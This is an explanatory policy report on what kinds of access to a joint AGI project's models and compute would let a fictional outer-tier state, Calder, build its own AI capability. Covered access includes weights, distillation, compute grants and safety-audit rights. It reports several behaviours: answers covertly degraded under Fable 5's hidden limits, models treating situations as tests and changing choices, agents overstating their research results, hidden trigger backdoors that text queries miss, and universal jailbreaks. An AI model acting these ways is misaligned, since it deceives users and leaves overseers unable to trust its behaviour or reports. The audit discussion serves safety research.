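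The published code, data and checkpoints provide some of the missing knowledge. Checkpoints are copies of the weights that developers save at intervals during training. With the data, the ministry could find out whether the model learned its Selvan from medical texts or from a few hundred badly translated web pages. With an early checkpoint, it could add good Selvan text before the model had finished learning, then repeat the later stages of training. It could also repeat the whole training process on a small model to test which mixture of languages works best. BLOOM, a multilingual model that more than 1,000 researchers built in the open, is one of Solaiman's examples of a fully open system. But a state without a large cluster still can't use these materials to build a frontier model.

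One change could weaken this argument. If a project succeeds in building AGI, its weights will contain a system that can do AI research. A state that held them could ask the model to write training code, prepare data and diagnose failed runs, and it would need fewer experienced people of its own. It would still need the chips, both to run those artificial researchers and to train what they designed. Among states that already have large clusters, however, full weights might come close to conferring the ability to build the next model. This gives a core a stronger reason to withhold AGI weights than it has to withhold today's. (A state with only API access might try to train a rival on the model's answers, which is a different route.)

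Placing people in the training team gives a state knowledge that no published file contains. Two Selvan-speaking engineers could ask colleagues why they dropped a data source, put Selvan documents into pre-training, and propose a Selvan medical test for the team to run before release. They would learn which approaches failed and how the team makes its decisions. If the project later expelled Calder, they would take that knowledge home, but probably not the weights. Their knowledge would also go out of date, and two people might see only a small part of the work. A job in the team doesn't include a vote, so managers could listen to the engineers and still release the model without any Selvan.

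### Why the levels are not a single scale

A higher level of access does not always include everything the lower levels allow. Calder's engineers in the training team might know more about the model than anyone who downloads it, and still have no right to run it in a clinic. A sealed copy protects patient records better than the owner's fine-tuning service but may be impossible to tune. Only some levels clearly include another. For example, a state with a model's full weights can do anything with it that an API customer can, given enough chips and skill.

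Access also varies in ways other than depth. Charnock and colleagues treat access to a model, information about it and the time allowed for testing it separately. A tester who sees every activation for four days could learn less than one who has text queries and good documentation for a month. Safeguards can differ too. Mythos and Fable customers can send text to the same underlying model, but an approved Mythos customer can get answers on subjects where Fable's safeguards intervene. A biomedical institute in Calder might qualify for Mythos while the ministry's clinics used Fable. Access can also depend on nationality. In November 2026, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.2 in a US government cloud region to verified American public-sector security teams, according to its *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (2026).

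The biggest complication is the age of the model. The ministry can have complete control of Llama 3.1 405B, whose training data end in December 2023, but only text queries to Fable 5.2. Neither kind of access is simply better. Suppose that Fable gets 92 of the ministry's 100 test cases right and a Llama tuned on Selvan consultations gets 84. The ministry would do better to use Fable on ordinary days, with names removed, and keep the tuned Llama ready. If it were then refused access to Fable, it would get eight fewer correct answers in every hundred, whereas a ministry with only the API would lose the whole service. If the tuned Llama scored 40, it would be a dangerous backup, and full control of it would be of very little use.

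Owners have reason to keep this pattern, because the newest models are the most valuable and the most dangerous to give away. A core could therefore satisfy a treaty promise of "full access to the project's models" by handing over the weights of a model it had stopped using. Calder's negotiators would need the treaty to specify how far Calder's model could lag behind the core's, as well as what Calder could do with it.

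## Can users turn access into the ability to build a rival?

An API keeps the weights on the owner's machines, but users can save the answers they receive and train another model on them, which is called distillation. The model that produces the answers is the teacher, and the model trained on them is the student. Users can also use a model to write training code or design experiments for a model of their own. A state that joined a project as a customer could use either method to gain some of the ability it had agreed to do without.

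Companies routinely distil their own models into smaller and cheaper ones, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges. Disputes arise when a company distils a competitor's model.

### What passes from teacher to student

Suppose a laboratory in Calder, the fictional customer state, wants its own model for diagnosing fevers. In the simplest kind of distillation, the laboratory describes a patient to the project's model, records the answer, such as "malaria", and adjusts its own model's weights to make that answer more likely. It repeats this for thousands of patients.

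The laboratory learns more from each question if it can see the teacher's probabilities. Say the teacher gives malaria a probability of 1/2, dengue 1/4 and typhoid 1/4, while the student gives them 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If the laboratory sees only the word "malaria", the student's surprisal is 2 bits. Training will make malaria more likely, but the answer contains nothing about the other two diseases. If the laboratory sees all three probabilities, it can instead reduce the student's average surprisal, weighted by the teacher's probabilities:

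1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 1 = 1.75 bits

The lowest possible average is 1.5 bits, which the student reaches only when its probabilities match the teacher's. So the student can learn from a single question that dengue and typhoid are equally likely and that malaria is twice as likely as either.

In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean showed how much a model's probabilities can convey. They trained a student model to read handwritten digits using a teacher model's probabilities, but removed every 3 from the student's examples. The probabilities still indicated which of the other digits looked slightly like a 3. After a small correction, the student recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. This gives owners another reason to withhold token probabilities.

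Reasoning traces are the written working that many recent models produce before they answer. The answer to a mathematics problem may be a three-digit number, while the trace runs to thousands of tokens and includes false starts and checks. The student model trains on all of it. The teacher model can also generate problems and grade the student's attempts, so that the student learns from the grades instead of copying the teacher's answers.

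Early results suggested that copying was mostly superficial. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly from OpenAI's ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers at least as good as ChatGPT's. But the models had picked up ChatGPT's confident style more than its knowledge, and more imitation data barely narrowed the gap on most ability tests. On a test of factual questions, training on general conversations lowered the largest model's score from 20% to 15%, while training on examples made for that test raised it to 27%, close to ChatGPT's 31%. The team concluded that developers would gain more from a better starting model than from more imitation.

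The Chinese company DeepSeek got much stronger results in January 2025. It collected about 800,000 examples, roughly three-quarters of them with reasoning traces, and used them to train six smaller models that Alibaba and Meta had published. One student with 32 billion weights solved 72.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American school mathematics contest, while the teacher, DeepSeek's own R1, solved 79.8%. DeepSeek also trained the same starting model by trial and error without a teacher, and that version solved only 47%.

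Far fewer traces can be enough if they are good. *s1* (Muennighoff et al., 2025) used 1,000 questions with traces from one of Google's Gemini models. Its student, also with 32 billion weights, improved from 26.7% to 50% on the same contest. These students started from better models than the 2023 students did, and mathematics suits the method because a developer can check the answers. Neither result shows that a student can match its teacher at everything.

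Distillation doesn't transfer the teacher's weights, its training data or the experience of the people who built it. The student also has to be a competent model already. DeepSeek's students had been pre-trained on trillions of tokens before they were trained on R1's outputs. Calder could start from a published model too, but it would still need chips, as well as continued access to the teacher to keep up with new versions.

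A model trained on another model's outputs inherits only some of its safeguards. Gudibande and colleagues found that models trained on ChatGPT's outputs wrote less toxic text than the models they started from. But the filters around a commercial model are separate programs that stay with its owner, and whoever copies the model has no obligation to preserve its refusals. Anthropic therefore warns that models built by illicit distillation probably lack protection against uses such as making biological weapons.

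For a country like Calder, distillation might be more useful as insurance against a cut-off than as a way to catch up.

### The campaigns alleged in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax. According to Anthropic, the companies wanted Claude's skill at coding, reasoning and using software tools, and DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers for use in training. When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. In a complaint to a US House committee at about the same time, OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek staff had got around its access restrictions to collect training material, according to *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'*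 (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网.

The alleged volumes then grew. In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it had found. By September it had named seven Chinese laboratories and attributed 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba operation, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). If each exchange were as long as a clinic consultation in Calder, all of them together would cost just under $10 million at Fable 5.2's prices. Long reasoning tasks would cost more. But Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the most expensive training run of 2025 cost about $500 million, so even a large distillation campaign could be cheap by comparison.

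Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, supported the accusations on 8 September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy. The agencies believe the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation.

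China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless the next day. It described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), which covered the June accusation, reported that Alibaba had not answered a request for comment. It quoted Tian Feng, a former research director at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who saw an attempt to "kick away the ladder". The ministry's defence of the technique doesn't address Anthropic's complaint about false accounts.

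Anthropic has evidence that outsiders lack, such as account records and the timing of requests, and it expressed high confidence in its attributions. But it has a commercial interest in the matter and had long supported controls on chip exports to China. Its broader claim, that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models, is harder to establish. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither Anthropic's figures nor the agencies' advisory measures how much distillation contributed to China's AI sector. Request counts show how much a company collected, but measuring what it gained would require training the same model without that material.

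American policymakers have treated distillation as a national security issue. A White House memorandum classed foreign distillation campaigns as a threat, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved without objection the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would penalise the foreign companies involved. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass the bill in mid-November. In October, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reported on another bipartisan bill, which would have the government issue guidance on defences.

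According to the Taiwanese news report *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), critics say the Act's definition of the offence relies too heavily on breaches of companies' terms of service, which vary and can change often. They want the definition to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, and to protect research. They also want the government to publish a summary of the evidence against each company it lists as an attacker. A joint project would have the same problem if its core could rewrite the terms of use and then decide which customers had broken them.

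### Fable 5's hidden limits

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a safeguard that made some answers worse without notifying the user. The company disclosed this in the model's system card, a document about its tests and safeguards (quoted in Willison, 2026). If a request appeared to concern the development of frontier language models, Anthropic could make the answer less useful by rewriting the prompt or altering the model's internal computations or weights. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

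Accounts differ on whether this safeguard covered distillation. In the passage that Willison quotes, distillation attempts trigger a separate response that users can see. WinBuzzer (2026) and *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, an article from the US think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, say the hidden limits were aimed at people suspected of copying Claude. The system card is the better evidence, and it describes the limits as applying to people who seemed to be building a frontier model, whether or not they were copying Claude.

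*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that some researchers and developers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage". Others complained that Fable had downgraded them for ordinary machine-learning work, The Next Web (2026) reported. If an experiment failed on Fable's advice, they could not tell whether the model had made a mistake or Anthropic had weakened the answer. On 11 June, shortly before the US export order, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the limits visible. Flagged requests would now go to the weaker Opus 4.8, and users would see each switch. Anthropic kept the restriction itself, which Willison also wanted it to drop.

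Secrecy helps against copiers because they may train on an answer without knowing it is degraded. It harms honest users for the same reason. If Calder's health ministry gets a visible refusal, it can complain or use another model, but it might put an answer it doesn't know is bad into its clinic software. Matthew Ferren argues in the Council on Foreign Relations article that allies won't adopt a model whose developer can silently reduce its performance.

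### Hiring the model as a researcher

A student model usually remains behind its teacher, but a model that can do AI research might help its user build one better than itself. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how far the company's own staff could delegate such work to agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks using software tools. In October, the agents completed without help an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%.

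The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. OpenAI also warned that researchers may have changed what they delegated, so the rise since March doesn't measure improvement in the models alone. In a hypothetical survey question, the median researcher was willing to give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep the agents.

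OpenAI's researchers also had a large cluster, private code and experienced colleagues who could notice when an agent had gone wrong. A customer state could buy similar agents without getting any of these. The median researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day at list prices. If 50 engineers in Calder each used that much on 250 days a year, the annual bill would be $30 million, not including the cost of chips for their experiments.

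Inventing a training method is harder than completing tasks that a researcher has already defined. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a study for Epoch AI, Owen and Bye (2026) tested the harder task by giving GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of chip time and asking them to devise a new way to improve a trained model. They compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes that method, which uses a model as its own teacher, with feedback such as error messages showing where an attempt failed.

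On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But its technique slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye adjusted for time. Even that gain seemed to come from methods Sol had already learned. Fable 5 achieved no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced better scores. Their reports also overstated the results, so a person had to check everything. Newer models, whose training data probably included the human method, did better but still did not match it.

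Another study, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. The study contrasts this with agents' progress on tasks where a computer can easily check success.

These results suggest that, in late 2026, access to a frontier model can reduce the number of engineers a state needs but can't replace a research team. Calder could use agents to prepare data and monitor training runs while its own people chose the methods. This limit may not last long. Owen and Bye describe recent progress as exceptionally fast, and a joint AGI project is meant to build a system that could do the rest of the work.

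### Defences that honest users pay for

Limiting how many requests customers can send is a poor way for a core to keep them from becoming developers. At 1,000 consultations a day, Calder's clinics would take about five months to pass the 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek. At 20,000 a day, they would pass MiniMax's alleged 13 million in less than two years. A limit strict enough to stop either campaign could force the clinics to close, and it still wouldn't prevent an experiment like *s1*, which used 1,000 questions.

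Anthropic also shares warning signs with other companies and is developing ways to make answers less useful for training. It looks for patterns too, such as many accounts sending very similar requests about one valuable skill. But a national diagnostic service would produce the same pattern, so the owner would have to know who was asking to distinguish it from an attempt to build a rival.

Identity checks would help the owner distinguish a hospital from a front company, though they would reduce privacy and cause delays. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because fraudsters used those routes most often. Universities and new companies are also among the first users an outer-tier state would probably want to give access. The checks would also do little to stop the state itself. Calder's government would be a legitimate customer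 with millions of saved answers, and it could later train a model on them without opening any false accounts.

Owners can also hide a model's reasoning. OpenAI has shown users only a summary of the raw traces since it launched its first reasoning model in 2024, and it gave competitive advantage as one reason. This keeps some of the most valuable training material from would-be rivals, but it would also leave less to check for a doctor in Calder who doubted a diagnosis or a regulator investigating why the assistant had missed a case.

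The remaining option is to forbid certain uses. Intelsat for AGI's limit of 10^27 operations would not prevent distillation, because training a student model like DeepSeek's takes only about 10^21, assuming a few thousand tokens per example. The project would need a separate ban on training models with its answers. That would also stop Calder from making a small Selvan-speaking model for clinics with unreliable internet, even if nobody there meant to compete with the core. The project could avoid this by distilling the small model itself and giving Calder the weights, or by licensing student models up to an agreed level of ability, but the core would then decide what the small model could do.

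A ban on AI research would be harder to define. An engineer adapting a published model to Selvan and an engineer at a rival laboratory ask many of the same questions about cleaning data, choosing settings and rescuing failed training runs. Anthropic expected its Fable 5 limits to affect fewer than one organisation in a thousand, but a national AI laboratory in Calder would very likely be one of them.

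## What would a guaranteed share of computing time provide?

A core could also offer outsiders time on its chips. A state in such a compute tier would bring its own data, code and staff, train whatever the rules allowed, and perhaps take the finished model home. None of the three designs compared earlier guarantees such time. Petropoulos and colleagues list renting out computing capacity among CERN for AI's possible sources of income, but a renting state's access would depend on the price and on whether any chips were free.

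Governments already share large research computers with people who don't own them, and their rules for doing so suggest what a compute tier might involve. Europe does this through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), which buys supercomputers with money from the EU and participating states. The US Department of Energy's main programme is INCITE, which covers its Frontier and Aurora supercomputers. The US National AI Research Resource and Britain's AI Research Resource are newer schemes with a similar purpose.

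### Dividing the hours

EuroHPC divides computing time according to who paid for the machine. Under the European Union's 2021 regulation, the Union covers up to half the cost of a high-end machine and receives time in proportion, so it never has more than 50%. For mid-range machines the ceiling is 35%. The rest goes to the host state, or to a group of states that share the cost and agree on how to divide their time. Suppose a machine costs €200 million over its lifetime and the Union pays €80 million, which gives it 40% of the time. If Calder put €10 million into the hosting group, it could reasonably ask for 5%. If it paid nothing, its researchers would have to compete for time within the Union's 40%, provided Calder was eligible.

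INCITE gives no country a quota. Panels of scientists rank the proposals, and staff at the computing centres check that each team's software can use the machine well. Under its published rules (INCITE, 2024), the programme allocates up to 60% of the available time. A separate programme tied to the department's mission allocates another 30%, and the centres' directors control the last 10%. Researchers apply between April and June and start work the following January.

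Applicants request much more computing time than INCITE can award. Historically, only the top quarter to a third of new proposals have won time, and the awards committee may give winners less than they requested. For 2020, applicants requested more than three times the hours that INCITE planned to award, according to Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (2026) reported that applicants for 2026 submitted 143 proposals requesting over 141 million node-hours in total, and that 75 projects received an award. A node is one of the many computers in a supercomputer and usually contains several AI chips.

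EuroHPC had awarded 145 million node-hours to 2,334 projects by October 2025, an average of about 62,000 each. *The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking* (Wood, 2025) counts 30,324 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, with another 27,104 on the way. *Access to the EuroHPC JU supercomputers* (2025), from the Czech computing centre IT4Innovations, describes three sizes of AI grant for companies. Beginners can get 5,000 GPU-hours within two working days, and more experienced firms can get up to 50,000 within four. Grants of up to 2.4 million GPU-hours require expert review, which takes about two weeks after each deadline, while the largest scientific projects wait six months.

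Winning hours doesn't reserve a set of chips for the user. A project that has used up its hours on INCITE's machines can keep submitting jobs, but they wait behind everyone else's. If a project uses far too little of its time, the centres can give the rest to another team after talking to the project's leader. INCITE keeps no hours in reserve, so even a team that wins an appeal must wait until time becomes available.

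### Two European schemes that resemble a compute tier

An AI Factory combines an AI supercomputer with staff who help companies and researchers use it. There are 19, and countries without one can set up an "Antenna", which connects their users to a factory elsewhere. EuroHPC JU's *Europe’s AI Factories network to boost innovation for European Startups and SMEs* (2025) lists 13 Antenna countries, including Moldova, North Macedonia and Serbia, which are outside the EU. According to the call for proposals, as reproduced by Ideal-ist, each Antenna must have an agreement with an established factory and can offer its national users remote capacity for training general-purpose models. It may also buy a small machine for fine-tuning and testing. Moldova thus gets a local support office and time on a computer in another state, roughly what an outer-tier country would receive.

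The EU's planned AI gigafactories come closer to guaranteeing computing time. Companies would build these much larger data centres with public support. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), the Union can support a gigafactory by buying computing time in advance, for at least five years, worth up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment. Participating states must at least match that amount, and each funder gets time in proportion to its contribution. A five-year purchase gives a state far more certainty than an annual competition. But no gigafactory is running yet, and the tender opened only in July 2026. According to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), up to seven are expected to start work within 18 months of their selection in early 2027.

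The rules that would matter most to an outer tier differ between the schemes.

| Question | EuroHPC supercomputers | INCITE | AI gigafactories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a larger contribution buy more time? | Yes | No | Yes |
| May users train AI models? | Yes | Yes, if reviewers approve | Yes |
| Can users keep results private? | Small firms can; most others must follow open-science rules | Yes, if they pay the full cost | Depends on rules still to come |
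| Do foreigners qualify? | Those in associated countries; others if the board agrees | Yes, with some nationalities barred | Those in associated countries; sensitive agreements need approval |
| Who can reduce or stop a user's time? | EuroHPC's board; the Union in an emergency | The computing centre | Depends on each host's contract |

Training is allowed, as a University of Michigan team received a million node-hours on Aurora for 2026 to build foundation models for materials science. The open-science rule would be harder for some states to accept. If Calder's health ministry trained a Selvan model on EuroHPC's free public-sector time, the ministry would have to share what it learned, while a core state could keep its own methods secret. That might suit a ministry that only wanted better clinics, but a government hoping to start a national AI industry would probably want to pay for computing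 time that let it keep its work private.

American programmes that allocate computing time are open to foreign researchers, with political exceptions. INCITE accepts researchers of any citizenship and doesn't require an American partner. However, Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *OLCF Policy Guides* exclude applicants from Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria, and forbid anyone else to do work on their behalf. Since October 2025, ACCESS (2025), which gives researchers time on American academic computers, has also refused users associated with organisations on several US trade and defence lists. The US government can therefore shut out a foreign laboratory by adding it to a list it keeps for another purpose.

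In Europe, eligibility depends largely on a country's agreements with the EU. EuroHPC JU's *FAQs* name Armenia, Tunisia, Ukraine and Britain among the countries whose residents can apply for time on some machines. Switzerland joined EuroHPC in 2019 and later dropped out. EuroHPC JU announced that it returned after completing its association with two EU funding programmes. A country in a compute tier could similarly lose time over a dispute unrelated to computing.

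### What a million hours can train

Nvidia's H100 chip can in theory do almost 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in AI training. In practice it spends much of its time waiting for data or for other chips. If it does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, then in an hour it does:

4 × 10^14 × 3,600 = 1.44 × 10^18 operations

A training run at Intelsat for AGI's limit of 10^27 operations would take:

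10^27 ÷ (1.44 × 10^18) ≈ 690 million chip-hours

A grant of one million hours would cover only about 0.14% of that run, but it would still be large by the standards of ordinary research. Norway's national research computers delivered a total of 4.98 million GPU-hours to nearly 750 projects in 2025, according to Sigma2's *Strong growth and new milestones in 2025 set the course ahead*.

A common rule of thumb helps estimate what the million hours would train. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the weights. For the first job in the table, suppose Calder tunes all the weights of Llama 3.1 405B on its 20,000 Selvan consultations, each 4,000 tokens long, and goes through them three times.

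| Job | Operations | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Tune Llama 3.1 405B on the consultations | 5.8 × 10^20 | 400 |
| Train a model with 8 billion weights on 5 trillion tokens | 2.4 × 10^23 | 170,000 |
| Train a model of Llama 405B's size on 15 trillion tokens | 3.6 × 10^25 | 25 million |
| Train a model at the 10^27 limit | 10^27 | 690 million |

Small jobs use chips less efficiently, so the tuning might take several times as long as the estimate. Even at ten times as long, it would use less than half a percent of the grant. Calder could tune several published models, compare them, train a small one from scratch and still have hours left for failed attempts. Running one copy of Llama 405B on 12 chips uses about 105,000 chip-hours a year, so the grant could also support thorough testing, with nine copies answering test questions. The grant would be a poor way to serve the clinics, because jobs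 on a research computer wait in a queue and a nurse needs an answer while the patient is in the room.

The million hours would not train anything close to a frontier model, and pooling grants would help little. Even if all of EuroHPC's 30,324 GPUs were as fast as an H100 and could work as a single machine, they would need 2.6 years to reach 10^27 operations. Many are older, and they sit in several countries. A draft by the Council of the European Union (2025) described the best AI Factories, with up to 25,000 processors, as "only capable of developing middle-range AI models". The final regulation softened this to "mainly middle-range". Petropoulos and colleagues also consider the factories too small and too scattered for frontier work.

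Under a stricter training limit, the same grant could be a problem for the core. MAGIC's proposed ban starts at 10^24 operations, and a million hours spent on one run comes to 1.44 × 10^24. A project with that rule would have to check how the state used such a grant.

A percentage of the project's chips could provide far more computing time than a fixed number of hours. If the project had as many chips as Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, one percent would be 17,000 chips, or 149 million chip-hours a year. That would be enough to train five models the size of Llama 405B every year, or to complete one training run at the 10^27 limit in nearly five years. Calder would then have a serious national AI programme, though still well behind the core.

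The percentage would also keep its value as the project grew. If the largest training run became five times bigger each year, in line with the recent trend, a fixed allotment of a million hours would fall from 0.14% of such a run to 0.03% within a year. Calder's negotiators would want a share of all the project's chips, including those it bought later. They would also want the right to use the time in bursts, because a model trained on hours spread evenly over the year might be out of date by the time it was finished. Calder would need a full year to use its 149 million hours on 17,000 chips, but only about five weeks on 170,000.

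### Building skill on someone else's machine

The best argument for a compute tier is that people learn to build models by building them. Calder's engineers would gain practical skills they can't get from published weights, and they would keep those skills if the core later ended the arrangement. Shared computers also come with staff who can teach the people using them. INCITE, for example, assigns each project a specialist, usually with a doctorate, who typically supports only four or five projects.

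Small grants can be enough for good work. IT4Innovations' *Karolina supercomputer users celebrate success at EuroHPC User Days 2025* reported that EuroHPC gave a best-paper award in 2025 to Özgür Uğur of NewMind AI, a Turkish company. The project had received 400 node-hours, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC User Days 2025 Awards* (2025). But one prize is weak evidence that computing time creates skill, since NewMind AI presumably had capable engineers before it applied. A country with few such people might leave its hours unused, and could then lose them under a rule like INCITE's. A million chip-hours spread over a year is also equivalent to running 114 chips continuously, which does not teach an engineer how to keep 100,000 of them working together.

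The host can see what its guests are doing. Oak Ridge warns users to expect no privacy. Its operator may monitor everything they do, open their files and pass what it finds to investigators, all without telling them. It also bars personally identifiable information, so the health ministry would have to remove anything that could identify a patient from its consultations before uploading them. A joint AGI project would have even more reason to monitor its users, because it could hardly enforce a training limit, or a ban on distilling its own models, without knowing what was running on its chips. Calder could ask for inspectors from a neutral body, or for monitoring that recorded the size of a run and not its contents, but it probably couldn't get complete privacy.

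One clear advantage of compute time over fine-tuning on an owner's service is that the user may be able to leave with the model. When a project at Oak Ridge ends, its members lose the use of the processors but have 30 days to retrieve their data, and the centre deletes whatever remains after 90 days. If a compute tier had similar rules, Calder could copy its small Selvan model home and run it on a single H100. Calder should make copies throughout the project, because a core that suspended it in a dispute might not allow the 30 days.

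Calder might do better to buy chips. It would need 114 H100s to supply a million hours in a year, which at about $25,000 each would cost $2.9 million before servers, electricity and staff. Calder would still have the chips at the end of the year, and nobody else would see its data. Shared time is more useful for occasional large jobs, since a project with 5,000 chips to lend could deliver the million hours in just over eight days. It would also be valuable to a state that couldn't buy chips, such as a non-member under Intelsat for AGI, though in that case the project's own rules would have stopped the state from buying them.

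A guaranteed share of computing time is also easiest to lose when demand is highest. EuroHPC must give the EU direct access to its supercomputers, on request, for emergencies and for cases the EU considers essential to its security and defence. A core that believed it or a rival was months from AGI could use the same argument to claim every chip it had.

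## What can safety research access change without training rights?

A core may find it easier to share safety research than chips or weights, because it would also suffer if its models were dangerous. In CERN for AI, for example, partial members could join non-sensitive research. A state with this access can look for dangerous abilities, weak safeguards or hidden biases in models that others train. But it can't fix the problems it finds, because only the owner can change the model.

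Suppose Calder, the fictional outer-tier country, suspects that the project's model favours core states when it advises governments on trade disputes. Calder's safety institute could investigate in four ways, each requiring different access.

| Method | What the researchers would do | Access they need |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | Describe the same dispute twice with the countries' names swapped, and compare the advice | Text queries |
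| Tests after fine-tuning | Train a copy to stop avoiding politically awkward questions, then repeat the tests | Fine-tuning |
| Interpretability | Look for a signal inside the model that marks a country as a core state, then alter it and see whether the advice changes | Viewing and changing activations |
| Study of checkpoints | Repeat the tests on copies saved during training, to find out when the bias began | Text queries to old copies, and training records to find the cause |

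### What text queries can miss

Say the institute tests 1,000 disputes and finds no bias. If the model gave biased advice at a rate *p*, the chance that all 1,000 answers would be unbiased is (1 − *p*)^1000, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.003. So the institute could be fairly confident that fewer than 3 answers in 1,000 are biased. But if governments sent the model a million such requests a year, it could still give nearly 3,000 biased answers. The calculation also assumes that the test disputes resemble real ones.

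A deliberate bias would be much harder to find. Someone could train the model to favour the core only when a request contains a particular five-word phrase. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there would be 10^20 possible phrases, and trying them all at a million a second would take about 3 million years.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that text queries are unreliable for finding hidden triggers. Auditors limited to text queries also can't test a safety filter separately from the model behind it. A developer who knows the test questions can fix the answers without fixing the underlying flaw. Auditors who can see gradients, which show how small changes in the input would affect the output, can use them to search for failures instead of guessing.

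For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), Bucknall and Trager reviewed published research and asked AI researchers what access they needed. Text queries were enough for many tests at the time, preferably after fine-tuning, but interpretability researchers often had to inspect and change a model's internals. Some researchers had dropped projects because they couldn't get access to a suitable model. Bucknall and Trager recommended research APIs that offer fine-tuning, token probabilities and families of related models, and that keep old versions available. Without the old versions, Calder couldn't check last year's finding.

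None of this requires giving researchers the weights. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which auditors run whatever tests they like on the owner's machines but can't copy the model. Of the techniques they list for studying a model directly, this arrangement rules out only copying. A core could therefore give outsiders almost complete access for research without giving them a copy of the model. In practice, developers decide how much access outside testers get, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

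*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every auditor should at least be able to query a model with text. Auditors can put the same questions to very different models, and the answers show how a system behaves. That second advantage has become less certain as models have learned to recognise tests. Anthropic audited Mythos 5.2 with interpretability tools and judged that in 43% of transcripts the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. The forum writer cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave little indication of how the model's behaviour changed as a result. If a model doesn't write down its suspicion, an outsider with only text queries can't see it. Calder's institute might get fair advice in every test and still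 not know whether Calder's trade minister would get fair advice too.

### Britain's early look at new models

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body founded in 2023, tests models that companies volunteer before release. It studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

The institute has often had to work quickly. Charnock and colleagues note that it and Apollo Research, a British testing organisation, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most models. With three weeks or less, testers can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they don't have time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

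The UK's AI Security Institute found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Its testers took minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting past a model's safety rules, in one generation of models and several hours in the next, roughly a 40-fold improvement. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says that companies use the institute's findings to strengthen safeguards, for instance against misuse in cyber attacks. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement the institute caused, since the companies were also working on safeguards.

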